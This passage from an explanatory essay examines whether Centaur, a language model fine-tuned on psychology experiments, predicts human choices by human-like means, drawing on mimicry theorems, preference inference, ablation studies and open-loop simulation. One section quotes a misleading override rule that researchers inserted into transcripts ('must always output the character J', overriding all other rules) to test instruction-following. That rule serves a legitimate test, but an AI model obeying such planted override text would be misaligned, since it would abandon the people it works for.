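- T\* = apply f⁻¹, then T, then f
- D\* = apply f⁻¹, then D

When the second theory's three steps run in sequence, each f is followed by an f⁻¹ that undoes it, which leaves D(T(E(S))). The second theory therefore gives the same response as the first to every stimulus, and it goes through a matching series of internal states.

In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter and say whether it is normal or a mirror image. On the picture theory, a person mentally turns a grid of filled and empty squares in small steps until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored letter. On the propositional theory, the person has a list of the letter's lines, lengths and angles, and changes the stated angle by a few degrees at each step. If each step is five degrees, a letter lying on its side takes eighteen steps on either theory, and response times would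 rise with the tilt in both cases.

Anderson argued that both theories need an extra assumption to explain this rise, namely that rotation happens in small steps. The picture theory may seem to predict the rise without it, but a computer can turn a grid by ninety degrees in one operation, so storing a picture does not by itself imply slow rotation. The data therefore test a representation together with the processes that use it, and a theorist can change the representation and still fit the data by changing the processes.

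Pylyshyn, who had defended the propositional side, rejected the argument in *Validating Computational Models* (1979). He objected that mimicry is guaranteed only in a trivial sense, because the second theory has to translate back into the first theory's representation, run the first theory's process T and translate the result forward again, all in the time the first theory takes for T alone. Anderson had anticipated part of this objection. He assumed that the second system could work fast enough, and conceded that if no simpler T\* existed, parsimony would count against that system. In the letter example, a simpler T\* exists because changing an angle requires no translation.

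Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the five fallacies Hayes-Roth alleged was the assumption that an invertible translation connects the states of rival theories. This objection is serious because real theories often discard different information. If a description records that one dot is left of another but not how far, nobody can recover the distance from it. The picture and description theories would then predict different answers to a question about distance, so an experimenter could test them by asking one.

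Anderson's theorem is therefore narrower than his conclusion. It does not rule out separating theories that retain different information, or finding independent evidence about which mental operations are fast and which are slow. But it does show that, without such evidence, a theory that matches people's choices and times has at least one rival that matches them too.

### What a person wants and how well she pursues it

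A person's behaviour can also leave her goals uncertain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer trying to infer a person's goals from her behaviour. They describe the person by a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and so can predict her perfectly.

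A common model of an imperfect chooser shows the difficulty on a small scale:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−b × d))

Here d is how much more she values A than B, and b is how reliably she acts on her values. If she takes A 80 per cent of the time, b × d must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. Many pairs of numbers satisfy this:

| b | d | The person this describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | prefers A |
| 2 | 0.693 | prefers A half as strongly, but acts on her preference more reliably |
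| −1 | −1.386 | prefers B, and chooses badly |

The observer could measure the 80 per cent more precisely by watching her make the same choice a thousand more times, but all three descriptions would still fit. Watching a different choice doesn't solve the problem either. If she takes C over D 60 per cent of the time, and b stays the same, then b × d is 0.405 for that choice. Her preference in the first choice is therefore about 3.4 times as strong as in the second, but the observer still doesn't know how strong either is, or whether she prefers A and C or B and D.

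Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without assumptions about the planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. They call the proof trivial, because the planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. So whatever software does on a person's behalf, its regret (the value lost by not acting optimally) is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

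Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. The more surprising result is that this doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward function. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour. Some absurd pairs contain hardly anything else:

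- She values nothing, and her planner is just a list of what she does in each situation.
- She values doing exactly what she does in each situation, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She values doing anything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Whatever the true pair of planner and reward function is, reversing both the reward function and the planner's response to it produces the same behaviour and needs only a slightly different program. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish someone who pursues her goals sensibly from someone who has the opposite goals and consistently acts against them.

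They also argue that the true pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of the planner would have to include such differences. The claim that the true pair is more complex is a conjecture, but the argument about reversed pairs does not depend on it. The simplicity results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen pair is short.

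To break the tie, the observer has to make assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. If the observer assumes that people choose what they value more often than not, b must be positive, which rules out the person who prefers B. To decide between the other two descriptions, the observer could offer the person a choice in which one option gives one more point, and assume that she values a point at 1 and is equally reliable in both choices. If she takes the better option 73 per cent of the time, b is 1, and if 88 per cent, b is 2.

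Any of these assumptions could be false. A father who lets his daughter win at cards may play the worse card almost every time. An observer who assumed he wanted to win would conclude he was a terrible player, and would still predict his next card correctly. People judge one another's goals and abilities all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

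Some reasons can still be discovered despite this result. If a shopper chooses differently when one expert's rating changes, that rating affected her choice, whatever she wanted. But a predictor could have a complete list of what affects her choices, predict them all correctly, and still be wrong about her goals.

### When a system has been trained to match

How much a match should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would have been if the hypothesis were false. Suppose, purely for illustration, that before seeing any results a researcher gives a probability of 10 per cent to the hypothesis that a model uses the human procedure. If it does, it has a 95 per cent chance of matching people's choices in an experiment. If it doesn't, it still has a 90 per cent chance, because its developers trained it on such choices. After a match, the probability that it uses the human procedure is

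(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.105

The match has raised the probability that the model uses the human procedure from 10 to only 10.5 per cent. If a model with a different procedure had a 5 per cent chance of matching, instead of 90 per cent, the same match would raise the probability to 68 per cent. The match is stronger evidence in the second case because a different procedure would be unlikely to produce it.

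A large number of matches does not make up for the weakness of each one, because the matches are not independent. Each match in the first case multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. If Centaur matched people in all 160 experiments of Psych-101 and the matches were independent, the probability would rise to 99.8 per cent. But once a model's training has worked on a hundred experiments of a certain kind, researchers should expect it to work on the next sixty as well, whatever procedure the model uses. The breadth of Centaur's success makes luck a poor explanation, but it does not rule out the main rival explanation, which is training.

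Even matches that the training did not reward may not settle the matter. Centaur predicts human response times, for example, though it never trained on them. But people take longer over more open choices, so any model that accurately estimates how open a choice is should predict response times fairly well, as Llama did even without fine-tuning. Centaur would therefore be quite likely to match human response times even if it did not use the human procedure.

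Philosophers have raised the same difficulty about evidence for consciousness in machines, and Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call it the gaming problem. Researchers look for signs of feeling in animals, such as whether an animal will give up something it wants in order to avoid injury. A crab that does this did not learn to from descriptions of people in pain. A language model, however, has processed enormous numbers of such descriptions and can reproduce the signs whether or not it feels anything, so the test may be informative about crabs but not about language models.

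Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober develop a related point in what they call the mimicry argument. A mimic has an outward feature because it resembles a feature of something else, which an observer treats as a sign of some underlying property. A harmless insect may have the stripes of a wasp because birds avoid wasps. Once an observer knows this, the stripes are no longer good evidence of a sting. Similarly, if a machine's makers designed it to talk like conscious people, its talk is poor evidence that it is conscious. They do not conclude that such a machine lacks consciousness. They think equally sophisticated behaviour from aliens would be good evidence of consciousness, since nobody would have designed the aliens to resemble humans.

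*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues, on the contrary, that if a machine and a person perform identically on every empirical measure, it is inconsistent to attribute consciousness to only one of them on the basis of performance. It admits that someone who thinks, for example, that consciousness requires biology may find other explanations of the machine's performance just as simple. A better reply to the argument is that a system's history is also empirical evidence. If two students hand in identical exam papers and their teacher knows that one of them had the answer key, the teacher can consistently draw different conclusions about what each student knows.

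But training a model to match human choices doesn't show that its mechanisms differ from human ones either. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) points out that further investigation might reveal mechanisms behind an AI agent's mimicry that are functionally equivalent to those behind human behaviour. In the first calculation, the match barely changed the probability that the model uses the human procedure, and did not lower it.

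### What performing well under change requires

On the other side, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove mathematically in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which describes what influences what, and how strongly.

Suppose an agent can see a barometer and decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Low air pressure causes both rain and a low reading. An agent that has only learned that low readings go with rain will do well as long as nobody interferes with the barometer. But if someone sets the barometer low by hand on a dry day, that agent will carry an umbrella. To do well in both situations, an agent has to respond as if it knew that the reading does not cause the rain.

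An observer can even work out the numbers in the agent's model from its decisions. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 50 per cent. The observer tells the agent that, with probability q, someone will make it rain, and that otherwise the weather will be left alone. If the agent puts the natural chance of rain at p, the total chance is q + (1 − q) × p. An agent that starts carrying the umbrella when q passes 0.375 must put p at 0.2, since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Richens and Everitt's proof uses such switches in the agent's decisions to reconstruct the whole causal model.

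The theorem requires several conditions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the things that it needs to know about. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather.
- No single policy is best under all circumstances, since otherwise the agent could do well without learning anything about them.
- The agent chooses optimally under every change of a certain kind, namely those that alter one or more variables directly, and random mixtures of such changes.
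- The strengths of the causal influences do not happen to cancel out exactly.

Even if the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, one can recover an approximate causal model. When the agent's losses are small, the model's errors grow in proportion to them.

In the successor, *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt drop the first condition and consider agents whose actions change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent must be able to pursue many different goals that take several steps, and fail only a little more often than the best possible agent. One can then recover from its choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. For example, one can have the agent choose between betting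 that an action will succeed at most k times in 100 attempts and betting that it will succeed more than k times. If the agent switches bets at about k = 30, it puts the chance of success near 30 per cent. The recovered model is more accurate for agents that can handle goals with more steps, but an agent that looks only one step ahead need not have such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

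These theorems are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's work. To calculate the chance of rain from the agent's switch, we must know when it considers an umbrella worth carrying and assume that it chooses well. Richens and Everitt infer what an agent knows by assuming that it is competent at a given task, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann ask what can be learned about its goals without that assumption.

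A forecast is also a decision, and Centaur's forecast does not affect the participant's choice. By the theorem, then, a predictor that forecast a shopper's choices well under every change to the ratings, the prices and other influences on her would need a causal model of them. It would have to represent which considerations make a difference to her, which is much more than a table of past choices contains. Centaur's tests outside its training data cover a tiny part of the range of changes the theorem requires, so they don't establish that it has such a model, though they indicate what stronger evidence would look like.

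Even a predictor that met the theorem's conditions would not have to follow the human procedure. The theorem covers the variables that someone can change and the decisions that result, but not the steps the agent uses to calculate those decisions. A causal model of how the ratings affect the choice would be the same for the shopper who stops at the first expert who rates the products differently and the one who adds up the ratings with the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1.

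## Removing information from the model's input

Researchers use ablation, which means deleting part of a model's input and scoring the model again, to find out which parts its forecasts depended on. The original score alone does not show this. When Centaur forecasts a shopper's choice from her transcript, it may be using the experts' ratings, in which case it at least responds to what the shopper was responding to. But it may be using only her habit of pressing the left-hand key, which has nothing to do with the products.

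A transcript has up to four parts: the instructions, the stimuli (what the participant saw on each trial, including the current one), the feedback after each choice, and the participant's earlier choices. Before deleting a part, a researcher has to work out how much accuracy a model that used it properly would lose. A model that judged the products as the shopper does could lose a great deal without the ratings, because it could only go by how often she presses each key. Without the instructions, the same model might lose very little, because a few dozen lines of ratings and choices make the task fairly obvious.

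### Measuring what survives

A rise of 0.10 in negative log-likelihood (the loss, for short) is serious in an experiment with two options and minor in one with thirty. To compare experiments, Oh and Gobet measure retention:

R = (ln k − ablated loss) / (ln k − original loss)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the loss of a forecaster who gives every option the same probability. R is 1 if the deletion leaves the model's loss unchanged and 0 if it raises it to ln k.

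Suppose an experiment has two options, and deleting the feedback raises a model's loss from 0.50 to 0.60. Guessing would give a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. The model's advantage over guessing falls from 0.193 to 0.093, so R is 0.093/0.193, or about 0.48. If the loss had risen to 0.75, R would be −0.29. A negative R means the model now does worse than guessing, usually because its predictions are confident and wrong. R can also become very large or very negative when the original model was barely better than guessing, because the formula then divides by a small number.

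### Forecasts with no task described

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, were the first of three teams to remove information from the input of Centaur or models like it. In one experiment, people choose repeatedly among thirty options, and neighbouring options give similar rewards. Xie and Zhu deleted the explanation of the task and every statement of the reward received, leaving the list of possible responses, a marker for each new block of trials, and the choices. In another experiment, people judge a quantity from several cues and answer with one of nine numbers. The team deleted the cues, leaving only a string of numbers. Centaur still predicted people's responses better than cognitive models that were given the whole task.

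Xie and Zhu also ran the opposite test, giving Centaur the full description of a problem but none of the person's earlier choices. In the expert-ratings experiment, for example, they gave it each pair of products separately. They report that Centaur did worse than the cognitive models without the earlier choices. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, and that it may have learned a shortcut that does not depend on the task.

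Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks under three conditions:

- They deleted the instructions and kept the record of each trial.
- They deleted everything except the choices.
- They kept the record of each trial but replaced the instructions with a misleading rule.

Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks both without the instructions and with the misleading rule. Given only the choices, it still beat them on two tasks. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate responses. But they report that in every condition and on every task, Centaur predicted people significantly less well than it did with the original transcripts.

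Whether these results are damaging depends a lot on how good the cognitive models are. Oh and Gobet reran Centaur on the same four tasks, with the following losses (their last condition also keeps a line listing the possible responses):

| Task | Guessing | Cognitive model | Centaur, full transcript | Centaur, no instructions | Centaur, choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty options | 3.40 | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 |
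| Judging from cues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| Accepting or rejecting trees | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Learning with several goals | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

(In the tree-planting task, Centaur's makers reported 0.38 for the full transcript. Differences in software may explain the gap.)

The cognitive models are a weak baseline here. In the tree-planting task, the cognitive model does worse than random guessing. Liu and Ding chose the four tasks on which Centaur best captures human behaviour. By the published scores, Centaur's lead over the cognitive models is also largest on these four tasks, partly because those models do so badly.

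The table also shows that Centaur can use the choice history as a shortcut in some tasks, but this shortcut is far from explaining all of its success, even in the tasks its critics picked. With thirty options, Centaur is 0.94 ahead of the cognitive model when it has the full transcript and 0.14 ahead when it has only the choices, so the history alone accounts for about a seventh of the lead. It accounts for nearly half of the lead in the task with several goals and none of it in the task of judging from cues.

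The opposite test, removing the history of earlier choices, is harder to interpret. A shopper's earlier choices show which keys she likes and, when combined with the ratings, how she decides. If she has sided with the best expert all twenty times, a forecaster should expect her to do it again. Centaur may therefore lose accuracy without the history because it can no longer infer her strategy, and making that inference would not be a shortcut. Only the tests that keep the choices and remove the ratings isolate simple habits, such as pressing the same key twice.

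### A rule that nobody had followed

The misleading rule attracted most of the press attention. Liu and Ding told Centaur that it "must always output the character J" whenever it reached the symbol that precedes a response, that it should ignore any constraints of meaning or grammar, and that this rule overrode all others. Because that symbol comes before every choice in the transcript, they reasoned that a model that followed instructions would always answer J and so predict people very badly, but Centaur did not do this.

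Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* misquotes the instruction as "Please choose option A" and wrongly reports that Centaur went on choosing the correct answers. Centaur's score was the probability it gave to what each participant had done, including the participant's mistakes, so it did not measure whether Centaur chose correctly.

That difference matters because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do. The participants had never seen the rule about J, so they went on accepting and rejecting trees as they saw fit. The changed transcript therefore looked like a record of someone who had received a strict rule and ignored it, and a good forecaster would expect that person to keep ignoring it.

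It takes very few choices to reach that conclusion. Say a forecaster starts out 95 per cent sure that a participant will obey the rule. People who obey press J 99 per cent of the time, and people who don't press it half the time. If the participant's first response is another key, the probability that she is obeying falls to

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.28

After a second such response it is below 1 per cent, and the forecaster should disregard the rule from then on. In the task of judging from cues, people answered with numbers, so none could have pressed J.

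Centaur's failure to follow the rule has two possible explanations. It may not have processed the rule, or it may have processed it but inferred from the record that this participant was not following it. The first response in each session would help to separate them, because nothing in the record contradicts the rule yet. A model that processed the rule should give J nearly all the probability there, even if that probability drops two lines later.

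The test without instructions has a similar weakness, which Liu and Ding recognise. One line of the tree-planting record gives a description of a tree's leaves and branches, the participant's decision to reject it for no points, and the 50 points that planting it would have earned. A reader could work out the task from a page of such lines, so there is little reason to expect a model to fall to chance without the instructions. Liu and Ding added the misleading rule to stop Centaur from inferring the task this way, but they left all those lines in place.

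Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the study does not refute the broader programme, because it covered only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the original text. But he said it did enough "to shift the burden of proof". His assessment seems fair for the claim that Centaur understands instructions. A larger study has more directly tested the separate question of whether Centaur uses what people saw.

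### Masking what people saw

Oh and Gobet removed information step by step in 32 experiments from Psych-101. They mainly tested eight of their small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They left out memory experiments, where replacing "apple" with "a word" would destroy the task.

In a new step, they masked the content of a transcript but kept its layout. For example, they replaced a line describing a particular tree, the choice and the points it earned with one stating only that the participant saw a tree, pressed a key and got some points. This tests whether a model ignores the meaning of the text and finds its answer from the regular arrangement of the lines, a possibility that earlier studies had left open. In the final step, they deleted the lines too and kept only the choices.

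They could calculate retention for 27 of the experiments. The columns for Centaur in this table are approximate averages worked out from the losses they list for each experiment:

| What the model received | Small models, mean R | Centaur, mean R | Centaur, median R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The layout and the choices, with content masked | −0.12 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
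| Only the choices | −0.26 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Among the small models, each drop was statistically significant, and all eight showed the same order. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither the choice history nor the layout is enough to explain how well the models predict people. They attribute 75.7 per cent of the total loss, a fall from 1 to −0.26, to masking the stimuli and feedback, 12.5 per cent to removing the instructions and 11.7 per cent to removing the layout. The abstract describes the 75.7 per cent as a share of what the models had learned, but that cannot be right on this measure, because the fall continues below zero and so the total loss is larger than what the models had learned.

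The choice between two products shows the effect most clearly. Centaur's loss was 0.06 with the full transcript and 0.08 without the instructions. Without the experts' ratings, it was 0.74, slightly worse than a coin toss. Centaur's accuracy in this experiment therefore depends on the ratings.

In other experiments, people's habits predict their choices well. In one card game, people repeatedly decide whether to turn over another card or stop. Centaur's loss there rose only from 0.21 to 0.29 when it had nothing but the choices, a retention of 0.83. A forecaster who notices that a person nearly always turns over another card will do well without knowing what the cards are worth. The instructions also matter more in some experiments than they do on average. In a task where people navigate an underground railway network, Centaur lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing when the instructions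 were removed.

The negative averages misrepresent the typical experiment. Given only the choices, the small models still did at least as well as guessing in 20 of the 27 experiments. In the median experiment, Centaur kept about a quarter of its advantage. Its mean is negative because five experiments had values below −1.

At least two of those five values come from the way the measure defines chance. In these versions of the two-step task, each trial offers one of two pairs of spaceships. The original transcript shows which pair is on offer, so the participant has two options and guessing scores 0.693. The masked transcript lists all four keys in its opening line but then shows only that there are spaceships. Guessing among four keys scores 1.386. Centaur scored between 1.15 and 1.23, which is better than guessing among four keys, but the formula still compares its score with 0.693 and produces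 values between −2.3 and −2.9.

Masked text also differs from anything in the models' training data, which may itself cause errors. A model may treat the phrase "some points", for example, as a real outcome. Oh and Gobet found four experiments in which the models did better with less text. In a gambling task with four decks of cards, mean retention was 0.63 without the instructions but rose to 0.87 when they masked the outcomes as well. They suspect that partial information can be worse than none, since a model may misunderstand the task and interpret the details accordingly. Another, simpler possible cause is that the masked transcripts begin with a line listing the allowed keys, which the transcripts without instructions lack, so this step adds some information as well as removing some.

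When masking lowers a model's score, the drop therefore reflects both the missing information and the model's unfamiliarity with the altered text. Fine-tuning and testing a second model on masked transcripts could separate these effects. Because the second model would be trained on such text, its score would show how well people's choices can be predicted from the information that remains. If it did much better than the original model on the same transcripts, the original model's unfamiliarity with the text would explain the difference.

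Confusion from odd text is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because the final step leaves hardly any odd text and Centaur still lost most of its advantage in the typical experiment. The columns are also similar, which suggests that the small models behave much like the one with 70 billion parameters.

### Shuffling the trials

A model could depend on the stimuli and still misuse them, for instance by treating the order of the trials as meaningful when it isn't. Oh and Gobet tested for this by shuffling the earlier trials 50 times for each forecast and measuring how much the forecast varied.

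They chose two experiments that differ in whether the order of earlier trials should affect a model's forecasts. In the first, 768 people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The experimenters drew each set of three independently and gave no feedback, so the order of earlier sets should not matter. In the second, 1,295 people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling those trials produces a series of offers that the procedure could never have generated, so a model that has learned how the experiment works should change its forecasts.

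As expected, the fine-tuned models' forecasts hardly changed in the odd-one-out task but did change in the money task. Oh and Gobet take this as evidence that the models adapt their use of information to the task.

The result is encouraging, but other explanations remain. A model that ignored earlier trials would also give stable forecasts in the odd-one-out task. A model that gave extra weight to the most recent answer would be sensitive to order in the money task without having learned anything about how the offers arise. Only one suitable task had independent trials, because most experiments in Psych-101 have trials that depend on earlier ones.

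The test also assumes that if the sets of objects are independent, the person's answers are too. But people get tired, or change their minds halfway through about what makes an object odd. Their recent answers then predict the next one better than their early answers do, so a model of the person should give recent answers somewhat more weight. Stable forecasts show that a model fits the design of the experiment, but it may still miss these changes in the people taking part.

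### Size, and experiments the models had not met

The ablations all used experiments that were in the training data, where model size matters much less than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the loss of the eight models by 0.188 on average, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters reduced it by a further 0.019. More data of the same kind would not help much either. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the training data for their largest model, the gain per doubling shrank from 0.016 to 0.008.

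Fine-tuning makes up for a model's small size on familiar experiments, but much less on unfamiliar ones. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, which had 14 billion parameters, on familiar experiments, but only three did on unfamiliar ones. So even if the models use the stimuli properly in familiar experiments, they may not do so in unfamiliar ones. Running the same ablations on the unfamiliar experiments would test whether they do.

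One of the unfamiliar experiments involves arithmetic, with two possible responses. Habits are little help here because the right response depends on the sum. Seven of the eight small models scored between 0.70 and 0.72, no better than guessing. The largest did better, at 0.66, and Centaur did better still, at 0.55. This fits the idea that predicting people who work something out requires some ability to work it out too, although a single experiment is weak evidence.

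Fine-tuning on human choices may even weaken that ability. Although the models became better at predicting people, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell significantly in six of the eight models, by 25 percentage points in the smallest and 12 in the largest. Part of the decline may be due to training them to answer with a single key press, which is poor practice for writing out a solution.

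### Using the ratings and reasoning from them

A model that reasons about the products as the shopper does must use the ratings, so a model that predicted just as well without them would fail the test. Centaur passes in this experiment, but so would many other models. Even a table of earlier shoppers' choices for each pattern of ratings would pass, because it is useless without the ratings. Models that count approvals, weight the experts or follow the best expert would pass for the same reason.

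Masking all the ratings at once shows that they matter, but not which ones matter or how. To find out, a researcher would have to change one rating at a time and check whether the forecast shifts only for shoppers whose strategy uses that rating. None of the three studies removed information in such small pieces. They show that Centaur's forecasts usually depend on the same material people saw, which rules out the crudest shortcuts but doesn't show how Centaur uses that material.

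## Letting the model act on its own

In most of the tests so far, Centaur predicts a person's next choice from a record of her earlier ones. If she has noticed a change in the experiment, her later choices show it, so the model can use them to predict what she does next without detecting the change itself. Researchers can remove this help by having the model take part in the experiment in place of a person.

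### Why the next choice is easier than the whole session

In one example of what psychologists call reversal learning, a participant chooses between two slot machines for 100 trials. Machine 1 pays out 80 per cent of the time and machine 2 pays out 20 per cent, but these chances swap without warning after trial 50. A participant might play machine 1 from the start, notice a few trials after the swap that it is paying less often, and switch to machine 2 for the rest of the game. She would then have repeated her previous choice in 98 of the 99 trials after the first.

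Now take a model that ignores the payouts. It gives a probability of 98/99 to whichever machine she played last and 1/99 to the other. Its average negative log-likelihood is

−(98/99) × ln(98/99) − (1/99) × ln(1/99) = 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056

Guessing would score 0.693. The model does so well because it is badly wrong only once, when she changes her choice, and it can copy the new choice on the next trial.

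When the same model plays by itself, it has no human choices to copy. The chance that it switches machines at least once in the ten trials after the swap is 1 − (98/99)¹⁰, or just under 10 per cent, the same as it would be without the swap. In more than a third of runs, it plays one machine for all 100 trials.

By contrast, a model that tends to repeat a choice after a payout and switch after a failure forecasts this participant poorly, because she stays with a good machine through its occasional failures. Even when set to follow its rule 78 per cent of the time, about the best setting for her, it scores about 0.52. But when it plays alone, it chooses the better machine about two thirds of the time, and it is back at that rate by the second trial after the swap.

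Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, call these two abilities predictive and generative performance. They compare the repetition model to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which is often right but cannot simulate the weather without past observations. In their demonstration, which used a simulated learner and a swap after 15 trials, the repetition model predicted choices better than the model that responds to payouts, but could not adjust to the swap when run on its own.

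They also tried more sophisticated versions of both models. One that used a weighted average of recent choices predicted better than a standard model of learning from reward, but only the reward model reproduced the change after the swap, which was the effect the experiment was about. The averaging model predicted better because it picked up a real pattern in the simulated learner's choices. Random noise inside the learner made successive choices resemble each other, and the reward model had no such noise.

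Palminteri and colleagues argue that researchers should reject a model that cannot reproduce the effect of interest, even if it predicts better than its rivals. In their survey of about 300 studies, up to 82 per cent of those that used computational models had not simulated them.

### Running a model without a person's record

An open-loop simulation has four steps:

1. The model receives the instructions and the first stimulus, as a participant would.
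2. It gives each option a probability, and a random draw with those probabilities selects one.
3. The rules of the experiment determine the outcome, such as whether the machine pays.
4. The researcher adds the model's choice and its outcome to the transcript, and the model chooses again.

Many such runs give a set of artificial participants, and researchers can analyse their data much as they would real data, as *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* explains. The random draw in the second step matters because the repetition model would never switch if the researcher always took the most probable option.

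A perfect predictor would pass any test that lets it act on its own. The probability of a whole session is the product of the probabilities of its choices, each given everything that came before. So a model with the right probabilities after every possible history would produce each kind of session as often as people do.

Actual models can fall short of this in ways that barely affect an average score. They may be wrong at rare but important moments. In the slot-machine example, a model that predicted the participant's one switch perfectly would improve on the repetition model by only 0.056. Models may also be wrong about histories that people seldom produce. A forecaster rarely receives such a history, because its input always comes from a real session, but a model playing alone can produce one through a few odd choices. It then has no human choices to bring it back, and its own choices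 limit what it can learn. If it never tries machine 2, it gets no evidence that machine 2 now pays. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about training on individual choices, where small deviations on each trial can add up over a session.

### Centaur as a participant

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Centaur could stand in for human participants. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. Namazova and colleagues would likewise accept a simulator of people that nobody could explain, provided it behaved as people do. The test matters in practice because Binz and colleagues had suggested using Centaur to try out experiments in advance, for example to estimate the size of an effect or the number of participants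 a study needs.

Researchers ran Centaur on three tasks, both as a forecaster and as a participant. They compared it with a smaller version of Centaur, the corresponding Llama models trained to follow instructions, and a specialised model for each task.

| Task | Choices to forecast | Centaur as forecaster | Centaur acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 32 runs of a simulated learner | Better than Llama | Weak change after the swap |
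| Horizon task | 31 people | Level with the specialised model | No effect of the number of choices ahead |
| Card sorting | 375 people | Worse than the specialised model | Many more errors than people |

The reversal task was the slot-machine game above, with the same chances and a swap after trial 50. The choices that Centaur had to forecast in it did not come from people. They came from a Rescorla–Wagner learner, a standard formula that keeps an estimate of each machine's value and updates it after every outcome:

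new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (reward − old estimate)

Both estimates start at 0.5. A payout from machine 1 raises its estimate to 0.75, and a failure on the next trial lowers it to 0.375. The learner chooses machine 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2.5 × d)), where d is machine 1's estimate minus machine 2's. This probability is 65 per cent after the payout and 42 per cent after the failure, so the learner can change its preference after a single bad result.

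Centaur forecast the learner's choices better than Llama did, but when the models played alone, Llama behaved more like the learner. Centaur changed machines less clearly. In some runs, it chose machine 1 every time after the first few trials, much as the repetition model might. In others, its share of choices for machine 1 stayed between 40 and 60 per cent, which looks more like random switching than a response to payouts.

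One possible explanation is that this version of Llama was trained to follow instructions, which here means winning points, whereas Centaur was trained to continue a person's record. After several identical choices, that record looks like one from a participant who always repeats, so Centaur may keep repeating the same choice.

The learner was simulated, so the result does not show how far Centaur's behaviour is from people's. People usually change their choices several trials after such a swap, so the runs that never switched suggest a difference. But some people may also fail to switch, and without human data on this version of the game, we can't tell whether Centaur fails more often than they do.

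The horizon task does have human data. In each game, a player makes four instructed choices between two machines, then either one or six free choices. With one free choice, it makes sense to take the machine that looks better, but with six it can be worth trying the less familiar machine first, because the player can use what she learns on the remaining choices. People do pass up the better-looking machine more often when they have more choices ahead, and then settle on the better machine as the game goes on.

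Namazova and colleagues measured how often each player chose the machine with the higher true average, according to the number of trials left. Centaur showed neither the effect of having more choices ahead nor a human-like rise as the game went on, although its training data included the horizon task. Centaur had predicted people's choices about as well as the specialised model, which they fitted to 25 of the participants and tested on the other six. But that model was another Rescorla–Wagner learner, whose formula doesn't include the number of trials remaining, so it could not have made the first free choice differently in long and short games either. Predicting as well as that model was therefore no evidence that Centaur had captured the effect.

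In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which is correct. After each card, they get a signal to repeat or switch the rule they used. The correct rule changes from time to time. A perseveration error means keeping a rule after the signal to switch, and a set-loss error means dropping a rule after the signal to repeat. The data came from 375 students, with a fifth held out for testing.

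The specialised model for this task divides its attention among the three rules. With the values fitted to the students, one "repeat" after matching by colour raises the attention on colour from a third to 0.98, and one "switch" then cuts it to 0.34. This model predicted people better than Centaur did and behaved more like them when it acted alone, while Centaur made substantially more errors of both kinds than people do. Card sorting was not in Centaur's training data, and Centaur was also worse at prediction, so this result is mainly evidence of poor transfer. The horizon task is better evidence that predicting people and behaving like them can be separate abilities.

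### The simulations in the Centaur paper

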